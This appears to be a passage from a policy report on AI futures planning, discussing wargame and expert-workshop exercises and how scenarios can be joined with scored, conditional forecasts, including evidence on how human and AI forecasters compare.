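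They described twelve recurring patterns. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Players constantly stole one another's AI models. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. Government policy was usually slow and reactive.

These patterns are useful for finding moves that a lone scenario writer might overlook, such as theft by a player who is falling behind. They are poor evidence of how often such moves would occur in reality. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Some results also reflect the players more than the world. For example, Americans who had been playing a president from one party found it hard to switch to the other. And because the players are states and AI developers, the game reveals little about employers, workers or taxes.

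Threshold 2030 was a two-day exercise on AI and the economy, held in Boston in October 2024 by Convergence Analysis, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Thirty economists, AI policy specialists and forecasters imagined the economy of 2030 at three levels of AI capability, drew diagrams of cause and effect, and discussed what forecasters could measure. An exercise like this can reveal where experts disagree and which causal links nobody has studied, but it cannot show which level of capability is likely, because the organisers supplied all three.

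Both exercises are now dated. When the experts met in Boston, the best models could complete software tasks that took minutes, not a day. The experts' diagrams of how job losses affect spending may still be sound, but their expectations of what AI could soon do are not a guide to 2027.

### Joining scenarios to scored forecasts

The most practical objection to scenarios without probabilities is that they do not help anyone set priorities. The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. An official who has five scenarios to prepare for but money for only one programme will probably treat them as equally likely or rely on a hunch.

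It is better to ask forecasters about a specific event that matters to the decision than to put a probability on each scenario. The finance ministry considering income insurance, for example, would need to know only whether the chance of an ungoverned boom was between about 15 and 72 per cent. Probabilities for whole scenarios would be less useful because a complete narrative has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, and the British scenarios overlap, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 per cent.

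Sarma and colleagues make a related case for combining the two methods. A minister cannot tell from a forecast of a 20 per cent chance whether a policy would change that chance, and Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why governments make so little use of forecasts. They recommend conditional questions, which ask what would happen under different policies, and expect senior officials will have to insist on them.

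Forecasts can also help show which scenario is unfolding. Suppose forecasters think there is a 20 per cent chance that heavy users of AI will cut their total staff by 2028 in a future like Augmented Growth, and a 70 per cent chance in one like Transformation Economy. An official who considers the two scenarios equally likely should raise the probability of Transformation Economy to 78 per cent if the cuts happen (0.7 ÷ 0.9) and lower it to 27 per cent if they do not (0.3 ÷ 1.1). The forecasts can also be checked, which gives the forecasters a track record.

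That record is what the field mostly lacks. Sarma and colleagues identify several gaps:

- Nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive until it does. A review of 95 older predictions about AI found that experts' answers looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.
- Being right about next year's test scores does not show that a forecaster can judge a vaguer, more distant event.
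- Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors.
- AI researchers know the technology but may be poor forecasters, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. Nobody knows how much weight to give each.

Scoring nearer events, as Todd did, fills part of the first gap, and AI can now make this much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An official who once needed weeks and thousands of dollars for a good forecast could soon get forecasts on hundreds of questions about each scenario.

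Scenarios depend on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred, and AI is least proven at these. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead readers about causes. Governments are more likely to pass income insurance when they already expect job losses, so high unemployment may follow the law without being caused by it. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

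Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of both gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Until forecasts of AI progress improve, a low probability is a poor reason to drop a scenario in which AI advances quickly.
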